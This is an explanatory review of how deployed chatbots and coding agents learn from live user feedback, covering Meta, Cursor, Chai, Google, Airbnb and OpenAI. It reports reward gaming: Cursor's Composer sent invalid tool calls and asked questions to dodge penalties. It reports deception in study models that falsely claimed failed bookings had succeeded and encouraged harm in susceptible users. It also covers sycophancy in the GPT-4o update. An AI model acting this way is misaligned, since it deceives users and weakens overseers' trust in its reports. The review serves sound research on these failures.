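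One result does favour learning from real users. With the same amount of data, training on conversations from 1,268 people worked better than training on conversations from ten heavy users. Peng and colleagues also got better reward models from the same amount of data when ten times as many people had contributed to it. A company can get this diversity from its logs without recruiting anyone.

### Feedback that the model wouldn't have expected

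A user's correction is most useful when it contains something the model didn't know, but that is also when the model is least able to tell whether the correction is right. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) calls this the Signal-or-Noise Dilemma. The paper's system, UNO, turns a user's comments into rules, such as "use a non-technical style", and rewrites the reply to follow them. It then groups similar requests and rules.

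Before training, the model predicts the rules for each request without seeing the user's comments. If its predictions for a group are close to the real rules, UNO trains a small set of extra weights on the rewritten replies and keeps them if a judge model finds enough improvement. If the predictions are far off, or the first approach fails, UNO trains a critic to predict the user's comments. The original model then writes a reply and revises it using the critic's comments. This lets surprising feedback influence the answer without directly changing the model that writes it.

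The main test used two models and four types of task, with simulated users providing the feedback. Ordinary DPO on all the rewritten replies and plain imitation of them each lowered the score in five of the eight cases. UNO raised it in all eight, by 0.8 to 6.1 points, and four of the gains were statistically significant. UNO also did best with real WildChat feedback, but the scores in that test came from a reward model trained on users' reactions, so the result isn't evidence that the users themselves would have been happier.

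### When a customer thanks the assistant for failing

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied what happens when a model learns from reactions every day. The models were very small (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters), and all the users were simulated. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge accepted.

In a simulated online shop, training on attempts that had truly succeeded raised the smaller model's score from 13 to about 63 out of 100 in two weeks. When the model judged its own attempts, its score reached 55 after one week but fell to 27 after two. Kongsilp then used a separate classifier to judge from the customer's reaction whether an attempt had succeeded. One version misclassified polite remarks such as "thank you so much for trying" as approval, and three of its five runs collapsed on the first day and never recovered.

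An improved classifier first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict, and discarded the reaction if not. Four of its five runs scored 53 to 60 after two weeks but only 9 to 22 by day 60, although at least 90% of the attempts they learned from had succeeded. These runs had only about two new examples a day, compared with about 20 for the model that learned from true outcomes, but Kongsilp didn't establish whether this caused the decline.

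Early mistakes were especially damaging. In seven of the 20 runs that used a classifier, the model learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those runs ended with scores of 3 or less. This may be partly due to the task, because the model learned little more than to complete a purchase instead of browsing until it ran out of steps. A few bad examples could undo that, though a larger model with more varied data might be less fragile.

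Customers' reactions were a less reliable sign of success in customer-service conversations from a later version of τ-bench. Customers can't see the database that records whether the agent did what they asked, so they often sincerely thanked it for work it hadn't done. The classifier interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. After 30 days, learning from the accepted conversations had lowered the larger model's success rate from 23% to 4%. Learning only from true successes also lowered it, to 13%, so misleading reactions don't explain the whole decline. About three quarters of those successes came from airline tasks, and the model got worse at the other kinds.

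### What users do after the conversation

Politeness matters less if the company looks at what users do. Kongsilp suggests learning from purchases, returned goods, edits and cancellations, though this remains untested. Purchases are already a goal of Jiang and colleagues' assistant at Meta. A company can see whether each conversation was followed by a purchase, but that measures whether the business got what it wanted. The customer might have bought the item anyway, or might return it a week later.

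A completed task is better evidence if the company can check it independently. The broadband company can see whether a router reconnected or a customer logged in with a new password. It can't check advice or an essay this way, and even a successful login doesn't prove that the assistant helped.

Length can be measured for every conversation, and Chai, which makes companion chatbots, has used it as a reward. A long conversation can mean that the user is enjoying it, but in WildChat, late messages are mostly repeated attempts to get something right. A reward for length would have risen during one of Kongsilp's failing customer-service runs, in which conversations grew from about 15 agent turns to 22 as the success rate on daily tasks fell from 17% to under 1%.

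Return visits are ambiguous for a similar reason. Someone who returns to a writing assistant probably found it useful, but someone who returns to a support bot the next day may still have the same problem. Microsoft counted each visit as a separate session, so if a customer answered "yes" on Monday and came back with the same problem on Tuesday, Monday's session still counted as a success.

### Scoring a reply or a whole conversation

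| Signal | How often it is available | What it can score |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs or emoji | When a user chooses to react | Usually one reply |
| Survey at the end | About 15–20% of sessions with Microsoft's bot | The conversation, for those who answer |
| Correction or rephrasing | 17–36% of later messages in the two large WildChat counts | The previous reply |
| Completed task | Every conversation, if the company can check the result | The conversation |
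| Purchase | Every conversation that could lead to one | The conversation, from the seller's side |
| Length | Every conversation | The conversation, but long can be good or bad |
| Return visit | Every user the company can recognise, after a delay | One or more past conversations, with the same ambiguity |

Verified task completion is the best of these signals for scoring a whole conversation, followed by a survey if the company knows who didn't answer. Adding up the user's corrections doesn't give a reliable score. Suppose each correction subtracts one point. A conversation in which the customer corrects the assistant twice and then resets the password scores −2, while one in which the customer gets the wrong instructions and leaves without a word scores 0. A policy trained on this total would learn to drive dissatisfied customers away before they complained. The total also misses any error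 in the last reply, because no message follows it.

Corrections can still help with credit assignment once another signal shows how the conversation ended. In the earlier example, GRPO penalised a good question along with the dead link that followed it. If the customer writes "that link doesn't work" before leaving, the developer knows which reply to penalise.

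## How do deployed systems learn from live users, and what have they gained?

A company can use its customers to compare two versions of an assistant, or train the next version on how customers responded to the last one. The early systems described below mostly learned from crowdworkers and used live users only to compare versions. More recent systems have trained on users' reactions, but mostly to improve single replies rather than whole conversations.

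### The production cycle

IterPO's rounds consist of deploying, logging and retraining. A full round, described below, also includes the checks that a company makes before it releases a new model to all its customers.

1. The company releases a version to some or all of its users and logs the conversations.
2. It removes private or unsafe material and usually keeps only a sample of the rest.
3. It computes rewards, either directly from what users did or with a reward model.
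4. It trains a new version.
5. It tests that version offline, on stored prompts and benchmarks.
6. It runs an A/B test, in which one random group of users gets the new version and another gets the current one.
7. It releases the better version to everyone and starts again.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a cycle at Meta, for the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta compared versions in A/B tests, typically giving each version 10% of the traffic for a week, and measured breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of the test period in which the average user was active, and depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all. The "lift" is the percentage by which the new version's figure exceeds the current one's.

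Depth can mislead on its own. Suppose half the users send 2 messages in the week and half send 10, for an average of 6. If a worse model causes half of the light users to leave, the average among those who remain rises 22% to 7.3, although nobody has sent more messages. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason to report both.

Traffic limits how fast a company can go round the cycle. Detecting a rise in success from 50% to 52% took about 9,800 conversations per version in the earlier calculation. A broadband company with 1,000 conversations a day would need 98 days to collect them if each version got 10% of the traffic, and about 20 days if each got half. Meta's characters have millions of users, so a week is enough to detect fairly small changes. (Some tests run longer anyway. *Grounded in Reality* describes a four-week one for an assistant that asks about symptoms and recommends over-the-counter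 medicines.)

### How the length of the cycle affects the data

Each update makes the logged replies off-policy, and the only way to collect new replies with real users' reactions is to release the updated model. Cursor, which makes a code editor, therefore releases new versions of one of its models throughout the day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

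Few companies can do this. At one update every five hours, the 200 updates in the earlier illustration would take about six weeks, and at one a month they would take almost 17 years. A company that releases monthly therefore has to make many updates between releases. The policy can write fresh replies to the logged histories, but the histories get further out of date with each update, and a reward model has to score the replies in place of users' reactions.

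Meta, for example, tested eight versions of its characters with the public between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. Nie and colleagues call the resulting data "near-policy", and they tested whether its recency mattered. They trained two models from the same starting point, one on conversation histories from the latest version's traffic and the other on histories from earlier versions. In an A/B test, the model trained on recent histories had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

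This is the closest live test to Gao and colleagues' comparison of old and fresh histories, and its result is in the same direction. Covariate shift isn't the only possible cause, though. Recent traffic also reflects what people currently want to talk about and which features the product has, and training on that would help a model even if its own style had never changed.

Human judgements go out of date as well. Nie and colleagues retrained their reward model whenever a new batch of annotators' preferences arrived. The table shows how often the model predicted the annotators' choice in each new batch, before and after training on that batch. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

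| New batch | Logged conversations, before (%) | After (%) | Annotators' own chats, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 57.2 | 72.1 | 50.3 | 64.4 |
| November 2024 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 51.0 | 62.8 |
| December 2024 | 61.9 | 74.2 | 54.6 | 66.9 |

When annotators chatted with the model themselves, a reward model only a month or two old did little better than guessing. Training a policy against such a reward model for long would be risky, even with fresh conversations.

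Airbnb cut the time between retrainings from months to weeks by having customer-support staff judge a language model's suggestions as they worked (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Agent-in-the-Loop*). The staff chose between two replies, recorded whether they used a suggestion and why, and flagged irrelevant or missing documents. In a US pilot, the helpfulness of the replies rose by 8.4% and staff adopted suggestions 4.5% more often. Support staff can be asked for feedback on every case, which avoids some of the selection problems of customer surveys, but they still judge single replies.

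The best evidence for daily updates comes from outside dialogue. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a model that suggests searches to shoppers on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. In a ten-day A/B test, updating it every day on shoppers' clicks raised the click rate. The test compared it with a model that got no daily updates, so the result doesn't show whether weekly updates would have done as well.

A cycle also can't be shorter than the wait for the reward. If the broadband company wants to reward a conversation when the customer doesn't come back within a week, each cycle will take at least a week.

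### Alexa and Google Assistant: live users as judges

MILABOT was the University of Montreal's entry in Amazon's competition for chatbots on its Alexa speakers. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes how 22 programs each proposed a reply and a policy chose which one to send. In their first A/B test, from 29 July to 6 August 2017, the researchers compared six policies, testing each on about 200 users. Users could rate the conversation from 1 to 5 at the end.

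The table shows four of the six policies. Before the test, Serban and colleagues also used importance weighting on old conversations to predict the learned policies' ratings.

| Policy | Prediction from logs | Users' rating | Average length (turns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple hand-written rule | – | 2.86 ± 0.22 | 31.8 |
| Picks the reply that crowdworkers would rate highest | 2.06 | 2.80 ± 0.21 | 34.9 |
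| Trained on past users' ratings of whole conversations | 2.45 | 2.86 ± 0.21 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning in a simulator | 2.08 | 3.15 ± 0.20 | 30.3 |

The Q-learning policy trained in a simulator built from logged conversations, where its reward for each reply was the rating that the second policy's model predicted. Both policies therefore relied on the same predicted ratings, and the main difference was that Q-learning also took account of later turns. Its lead of 0.35 is more than twice the standard error, which is some evidence that taking account of later turns helped.

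The evidence that Q-learning was the best of the six policies is weaker. Serban and colleagues report that it was significantly better than each of the others, but they used one-sided tests and didn't correct for making five comparisons. A two-sided test comparing Q-learning with the hand-written rule gives a p-value of about 0.06. They also ignored unrated conversations, and note that people who don't rate are likely to have been dissatisfied.

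The policy that learned directly from live users' ratings did no better than the hand-written rule. It had the longest conversations, although the difference from Q-learning is small enough to be noise. Estimates from logs had ranked it first by a clear margin, perhaps because it was trained to maximize the same importance-weighted estimate. Serban and colleagues capped the weights to reduce noise and warned that this biased the estimate.

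Google ran a larger test in its voice assistant from December 2021 to January 2022. Cohen, Ryu and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system that talks about animals. At each step, the system draws up to 30 candidate facts, sounds, quizzes and questions from various sources, and the policy chooses which to add to the reply. The policy uses a Q-function learned from about 20,000 conversations that a dozen paid raters held and scored. Training therefore optimised for whole conversations, but it used the raters' scores rather than live users' reactions. The control was a model trained only to predict the raters' immediate scores.

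The live test included eight reinforcement-learning versions. Paid raters had already scored them all, from −3 to 7, and the table compares the versions they scored lowest and highest. All figures except the raters' scores are changes relative to the control.

| Measure | Raters' least favourite | Raters' favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' score | 5.17 | 6.53 |
| Conversation length | +30% | −0.7% |
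| User accepts an offer or answers a question | +8% | −8% |
| User turns an offer down | +112% | +41% |
| Explicit praise | +32% | −6% |
| Explicit complaints | −18% | +27% |

Real users reversed the raters' ranking, and Google deployed the version that the raters had liked least. Raters and users probably wanted different things. Cohen and colleagues point out that raters may carry on after an awkward moment when a user would leave, and that raters tend to judge each reply on its immediate merits. Cohen and colleagues also suggest that the raters' scores were noisy, but noise is unlikely to explain the gap between 5.17 and 6.53. Each version had 200 rated dialogues, so the gap is about seven standard errors if the dialogues were independent.

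The two versions also weighted future rewards differently. The users' favourite had a discount of 0.95, so a reward ten steps later kept 60% of its value, compared with 11% for the raters' favourite, which had a discount of 0.8. The users' favourite took more risks, ending 20% more of its turns with a question. As a result, users turned down many more offers, but they often carried on talking about something else.

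The 30% increase (32% in the paper's text) probably overstates the benefit. It is the best of eight results, and the paper's table gives no error ranges. Conversations could also end because the policy's own score for its next reply was too low, so a policy that gave its replies higher scores would have had longer conversations even if the replies were no better.

### Chai: choosing among replies without retraining

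Chai's experiments used live users' behaviour as the reward, but didn't change the chatbot's weights. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a small reward model on logged conversations to predict behaviour such as whether the user would send another message. The chatbot, a fine-tuned version of the open model GPT-J 6B, then wrote four replies to each message, and the user saw the one the reward model scored highest.

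Choosing among four replies from the chatbot is quick to set up and fairly safe, because it can make a reply at most four times as likely. The gains are limited, though, because the system can only send replies the chatbot would have written anyway. Writing 16 replies instead of four made conversations 13.6% longer but took four times as much computing. One extra second of waiting shortened conversations by 3%.

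Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models over 30 days, each with its own group of new users. Retention is the share of users still chatting on day 30. The figures are changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| User sends another message | +23.6% | +12.1% ± 4.4 |
| User doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% ± 4.5 |
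| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% ± 4.5 |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest gain in retention. The abstract links an increase in conversation length of up to 70% to a rise in retention of more than 30%, but that rise came from the test in which conversations grew by 17%. The largest increase in length in the paper's results tables is 51%, from a separate test, and the tables list no retention figure with it.

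All these reward models score one reply at a time. Those that predict whether the user will keep writing do so only one or two messages ahead, and none estimates how the rest of the conversation will go. Irvine and colleagues left retraining the chatbot on its newest conversations to future work.

### Meta AI and the Love reaction

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, retrained the policy. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can respond to a message with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About one message in 1,000 gets one. Han and colleagues chose this signal partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later, though this correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people return.

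A reward model was trained on a million messages, a tenth of them with Love reactions, to predict whether a reply would get one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions in live tests. None of those versions had been trained to raise the score, so the correlation may not hold for a version that is.

Training combined the Love reward with rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. The Love reward's own weight was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one. In each of about 10,000 steps, the policy generated four replies to every prompt in a batch and learned from the best. This optimised single replies to fixed conversation histories. Each version then received at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

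| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Love reactions rose from about 1,000 per million messages to 1,097 and 1,280. The 95% interval for the smaller gain is 0.7% to 18.7%, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every message as independent, although many came from the same people. The evidence for the larger gain is much stronger.

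Both trained versions sounded more cheerful and bubbly. They improved most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The aggressive version also ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time.

People often give a heart as they leave, which explains the goodbyes. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart. The reward model could learn that goodbyes and hearts go together, but not that the user had already decided to leave. The word itself can't explain much of the gain, because if messages with "bye" were still twice as likely to get a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase Love reactions by only about 2%.

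A broader tendency to end conversations might matter more. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and shorter conversations raise the rate of reactions per reply. Suppose one conversation in 100 earns a heart, always at the end. If the average conversation shrinks from ten replies to eight, the rate per reply rises by 25%, even though users give no more hearts. Counting hearts per user or per conversation would show whether this happened. A reward for the whole conversation could also have penalised an unnecessary goodbye for cutting off the user's further questions.

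Han and colleagues found the moderate version a reasonable balance, and they suggest counting the Love reward only when a reply is also helpful. That condition should stop most of the needless goodbyes. But scoring each reply's helpfulness separately could still undervalue a good clarifying question.

### Meta's characters: 15 versions

Nie and colleagues gave users' reactions a smaller role. In their training cycle for Meta's AI characters, the main reward came from annotators who chose the more engaging of two replies. They used models that predicted users' behaviour, such as whether someone would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, only to help select replies for the policy to imitate before reinforcement learning began.

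They had found these models too easy to exploit. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but did give one to the answer that followed, so the model favoured long answers over questions. Users also gave a thumbs-up at the end of conversations, where flattery and good wishes are common. And the model gave too much weight to whether the user was already happy before the reply.

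The reinforcement learning optimised single replies to fixed histories. Nie and colleagues chose this to avoid having to simulate the rest of each conversation.

Seven of the eight public versions improved on the one they were tested against, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Version 12, the exception, left breadth unchanged and lowered depth by 2.9%. In offline tests, the reward model trained on user traffic had scored its replies above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50 to 65%. But on conversations from internal testers, the figure was 43.7%. Version 12 also used far more emojis than earlier versions. Nie and colleagues concluded that it had overfitted to the reward model, and now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

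Some of the gains came from new features rather than learning. Version 9 let users request images, which raised breadth by 1.7%, and version 10 let the characters send images unprompted. Switching the training algorithm from online DPO to GRPO raised breadth by 1.5%, and using recent histories raised it by 1.6%. These gains are all useful for a product with millions of users, but learning from fresh data raised breadth no more than adding a feature did. Novelty could also account for part of a lift measured over only a week.

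### Cursor: a new version every few hours

Cursor has the fastest cycles described here. Its Tab model watches a programmer type and suggests the next edit, which the programmer accepts or ignores. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate the training with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for a suggestion is

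0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent whenever p is below 25%. (The actual reward is more complicated.) The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers probably accepted about as many suggestions as before and had to ignore far fewer bad ones. This is the clearest success among these cases, but each suggestion is a single step with an almost immediate reward, which makes it much easier to learn from than a conversation.

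Cursor's coding agent, Composer, is closer to a dialogue model, since it takes instructions as well as reading files, running commands and editing code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle that takes about five hours. In each cycle, they collect billions of tokens from use of the current version, turn users' responses into rewards, update the weights, check the result on a set of coding tests and release it. They want the data to be almost fully on-policy because the rewards are noisy even with on-policy data, and older data would make it easier to over-optimise a behaviour.

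In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These are Cursor's own figures, reported without sample sizes or error ranges. The new version was also 10.3% faster, which alone could have pleased users.

This cycle is too short for a week-long A/B test of every version, so a checkpoint needs to pass only offline tests before release. Meta's version 12 shows that a model can do well on an offline measure and still disappoint users. But Cursor can replace a bad update within hours.

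Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer began to send invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. This could happen even if training never rewarded those calls. Penalties for failed attempts at hard tasks made those attempts less likely, and the lost probability could shift to invalid calls, the only option that was never penalized. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

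The second was asking questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Suppose a kept edit earns 1, a rejected edit earns −1 and a question earns 0. If an edit has a 40% chance of being kept, its expected reward is −0.2, so asking a question is better. Asking is sensible if the answer makes the edit more likely to succeed. But if the chance stays at 40%, asking again is also better than editing, and the user may never get an edit. Composer's rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

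### Why questions are hard to reward

Training on Love reactions halved the number of follow-up questions, while training on Cursor's reward led the model to ask too many. Neither reward linked a question to what happened after the user answered it. Love reactions credited the final answer, and Cursor's reward let the model avoid the penalty for a bad edit by asking a question, whether or not the next edit was any better.

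A reward for the whole conversation would make that connection, but the live systems that optimised whole conversations mostly got their rewards elsewhere.

| System | Where the reward came from | What the training optimised |
|---|---|---|
| MILABOT, best policy | Crowdworkers, in a simulator built from logs | Whole conversations |
| Google Assistant | Paid raters | Whole conversations |
| Chai | Whether users continued or asked for another reply | Single replies, with no retraining of the chatbot |
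| Meta AI | Love reactions, with annotators for helpfulness and safety | Single replies |
| Meta's characters | Mostly annotators | Single replies |
| Airbnb support | Support staff | Single replies and document search |
| Cursor Composer | Edits and users' follow-ups | Mostly single edits |

The exception is the MILABOT policy trained on users' ratings of whole conversations, which did no better than a hand-written rule. The experiment was small and used old data and much weaker models, so we can infer little from it about what a current model could learn this way. IterPO is the most direct attempt, but its published results come from simulated negotiations.

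Cursor may soon have to learn from longer interactions. Most users currently respond within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for several hours at a time and users to judge the finished result. They expect this feedback to be less frequent but clearer than a reaction to one edit. It will also arrive later, so Cursor will have to wait longer between updates or train on data from older versions.

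## What do users risk when a model learns from them?

Live training at Meta and Cursor had side effects such as needless goodbyes and too many questions, which mostly wasted users' time. But people also ask chatbots about their health, their relationships and whether their beliefs are true, and a model that has learned to please them can do serious harm. Learning from users also exposes them to untested replies, turns their private conversations into training data, and gives anyone with an account some influence over a model that others use.

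### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how the company chose among many candidate versions. OpenAI first narrowed the field to the handful that did best on intelligence and safety tests, then ran A/B tests. Users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

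The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant language. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) during hands-on testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss it. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so it weighed good A/B results against the impressions of a few testers and decided to release the update.

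The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained about the flattery. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a later post, it added that the changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no comparison with a model trained without the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so we can't tell how much those ratings contributed.

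OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to try some versions on volunteers first.

Withdrawing HH didn't end the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so its thumbs reward can't explain most of what happened that spring and summer. Case reports also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

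In addition to thumbs ratings, OpenAI used millions of users' choices between two answers to train updates to GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, restored it for paying subscribers after protests, and withdrew it in February 2026. One user who protested said the model had talked him out of suicide. The warmth that harmed some users evidently mattered a great deal to others, so an average rating is a poor guide to whether a model is safe.

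### Why ratings reward agreement

Users don't need a strong taste for flattery to make a model sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that the direction of the change depends on whether agreeing replies earn a higher average reward. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the original model endorses it with probability p. With the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, a small amount of training changes that probability by about

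η × p(1 − p) × (average reward for endorsing − average reward for not endorsing)

where η again sets how far the policy may move. If the model endorses the belief 20% of the time and endorsing earns 0.4 more, setting η to 1 raises the rate to about 27%. Setting η to 5 raises it to 65%, although users' preferences haven't changed. (Both figures are exact solutions for the case in which replies differ in reward only through endorsement. The formula above gives 26% for the first.)

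Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with the user, just large enough to keep agreement from increasing. In this example the penalty would be 0.4. It is hard to know when to apply it, because users are often right, and a model penalised for all agreement would learn to contradict them.

Ordinary users seem to trust a model more when it agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. It also found that after a brief conversation with a sycophantic model, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict.

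### Models that learned to manipulate simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), published before the GPT-4o update, showed that this could go much further. In its experiment, a language model played users who gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

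In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket but its booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the tool's output, and they gave bad ratings when the assistant told them about the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users wanted approval for harmful behaviour such as drug abuse or violence, and the model learned to encourage them. The original model had behaved well in almost all of these situations, but a few rounds of training changed that.

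The researchers then changed the second setting so that only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background, such as signs that they depended on the chatbot, and behaved properly with the other 98%.

A small minority can have this effect because a policy can send different replies to different people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that encouragement raises the share of good ratings from 40% to 90% among the susceptible 2% of users, but lowers it from 80% to 10% among everyone else. Encouraging everybody would lower the overall share from 79.2% to 11.6%. Encouraging only the susceptible users would raise it to 80.2%, which would appear in an A/B test as a one-point improvement.

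The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried often worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, though it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about success, but the model talked users out of booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little difference between the manipulative models and the original.

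These results depend on simulated users that the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour. In one setting, users asked for advice about a harmful act. Those who went ahead always had a good experience and rated later replies more highly, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The conversations also had only one or two turns. Exploratory training over as many as ten steps was unstable and didn't noticeably increase the harm. The experiment therefore shows the effect of training on exploitable feedback, but doesn't measure how much of it real users give.

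Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to search 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for replies that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over value judgements and personal decisions to the model. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for these harms received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

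The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average when users had acted on the model's words in ways that didn't reflect their own values, and many of these users expressed regret. But the share was above average when users had apparently come to believe something false. The ratings therefore seem to reflect harm only when users have noticed it. The comparison doesn't show how the same users would have rated a better reply, because each saw only one reply.

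A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies didn't correct the problem either. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts to provoke replies of this kind, sampled up to 32 replies to each, and picked the one the reward model scored highest. Picking from more replies didn't reduce the rate of harmful ones or raise it much. Such a reward model would do little to counteract a thumbs reward that favoured harmful replies.

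### Waiting for the outcome before asking for a rating

Asking users for their rating later can reduce the assistant's incentive to mislead them. When users rate a conversation as it ends, they have to predict how well the advice will turn out, and the assistant can raise the rating by making them too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets raters see the consequences before they rate.

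Real consequences can take weeks to appear and may be harmful, so the researchers simulate them. After a conversation with a shopping assistant, a language model playing the customer decides what to buy, then learns whether the product has the required features. If the assistant falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, the customer may still buy it, but gives a rating only after discovering the truth. The simulation may contain errors, but they don't depend on what the assistant says, so misleading the customer doesn't help the assistant exploit those errors.

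To test the result, Liang and colleagues gave 200 people requirements for a purchase and had each shop with one of two assistants. Ratings range from 1 to 5. Utility is −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price available for one divided by the price paid.

| Training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Utility | Regretted the decision |
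|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have found no meaningful difference between the assistants. This is strong evidence that the timing of a rating matters, although the task was artificial. Participants chose from a few set questions, and the answers were written in advance. A language model also supplied the training ratings, so "immediate ratings" here doesn't mean ratings from customers.

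The method could also miss cases where an assistant wrongly puts people off a good product, much as Williams and colleagues' model talked users out of booking, because people who bought nothing learned nothing more before giving their second rating.

### Long-term rewards can favour dependence

A conversation-level reward can correct some short-sighted ratings, for example by penalising flattery that led a user further from the truth. This could matter especially for false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues found that in most conversations that risked distorting someone's view of reality, the risk grew as the conversation went on, so each reply might have looked fairly harmless on its own.

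A reward that covers only what happens before the conversation ends can be high even when the model has failed the user. A user who wrongly thinks a ticket is booked will leave happy and discover the problem at the airport. Measuring what happens after the conversation helps only if the company measures something that is good for the user.

Suppose someone asks for advice after a quarrel with a friend. The assistant can agree that the friend was wrong, or suggest asking for the friend's side of the story. The table uses invented figures and assumes that 60% of users who don't make up with their friend return the next day to talk about it, while those who do don't return.

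| What the company rewards | Agreeing | Suggesting a talk |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up at the end | 70% | 50% |
| Return the next day | 42% | 24% |
| Friends have made up | 30% | 60% |

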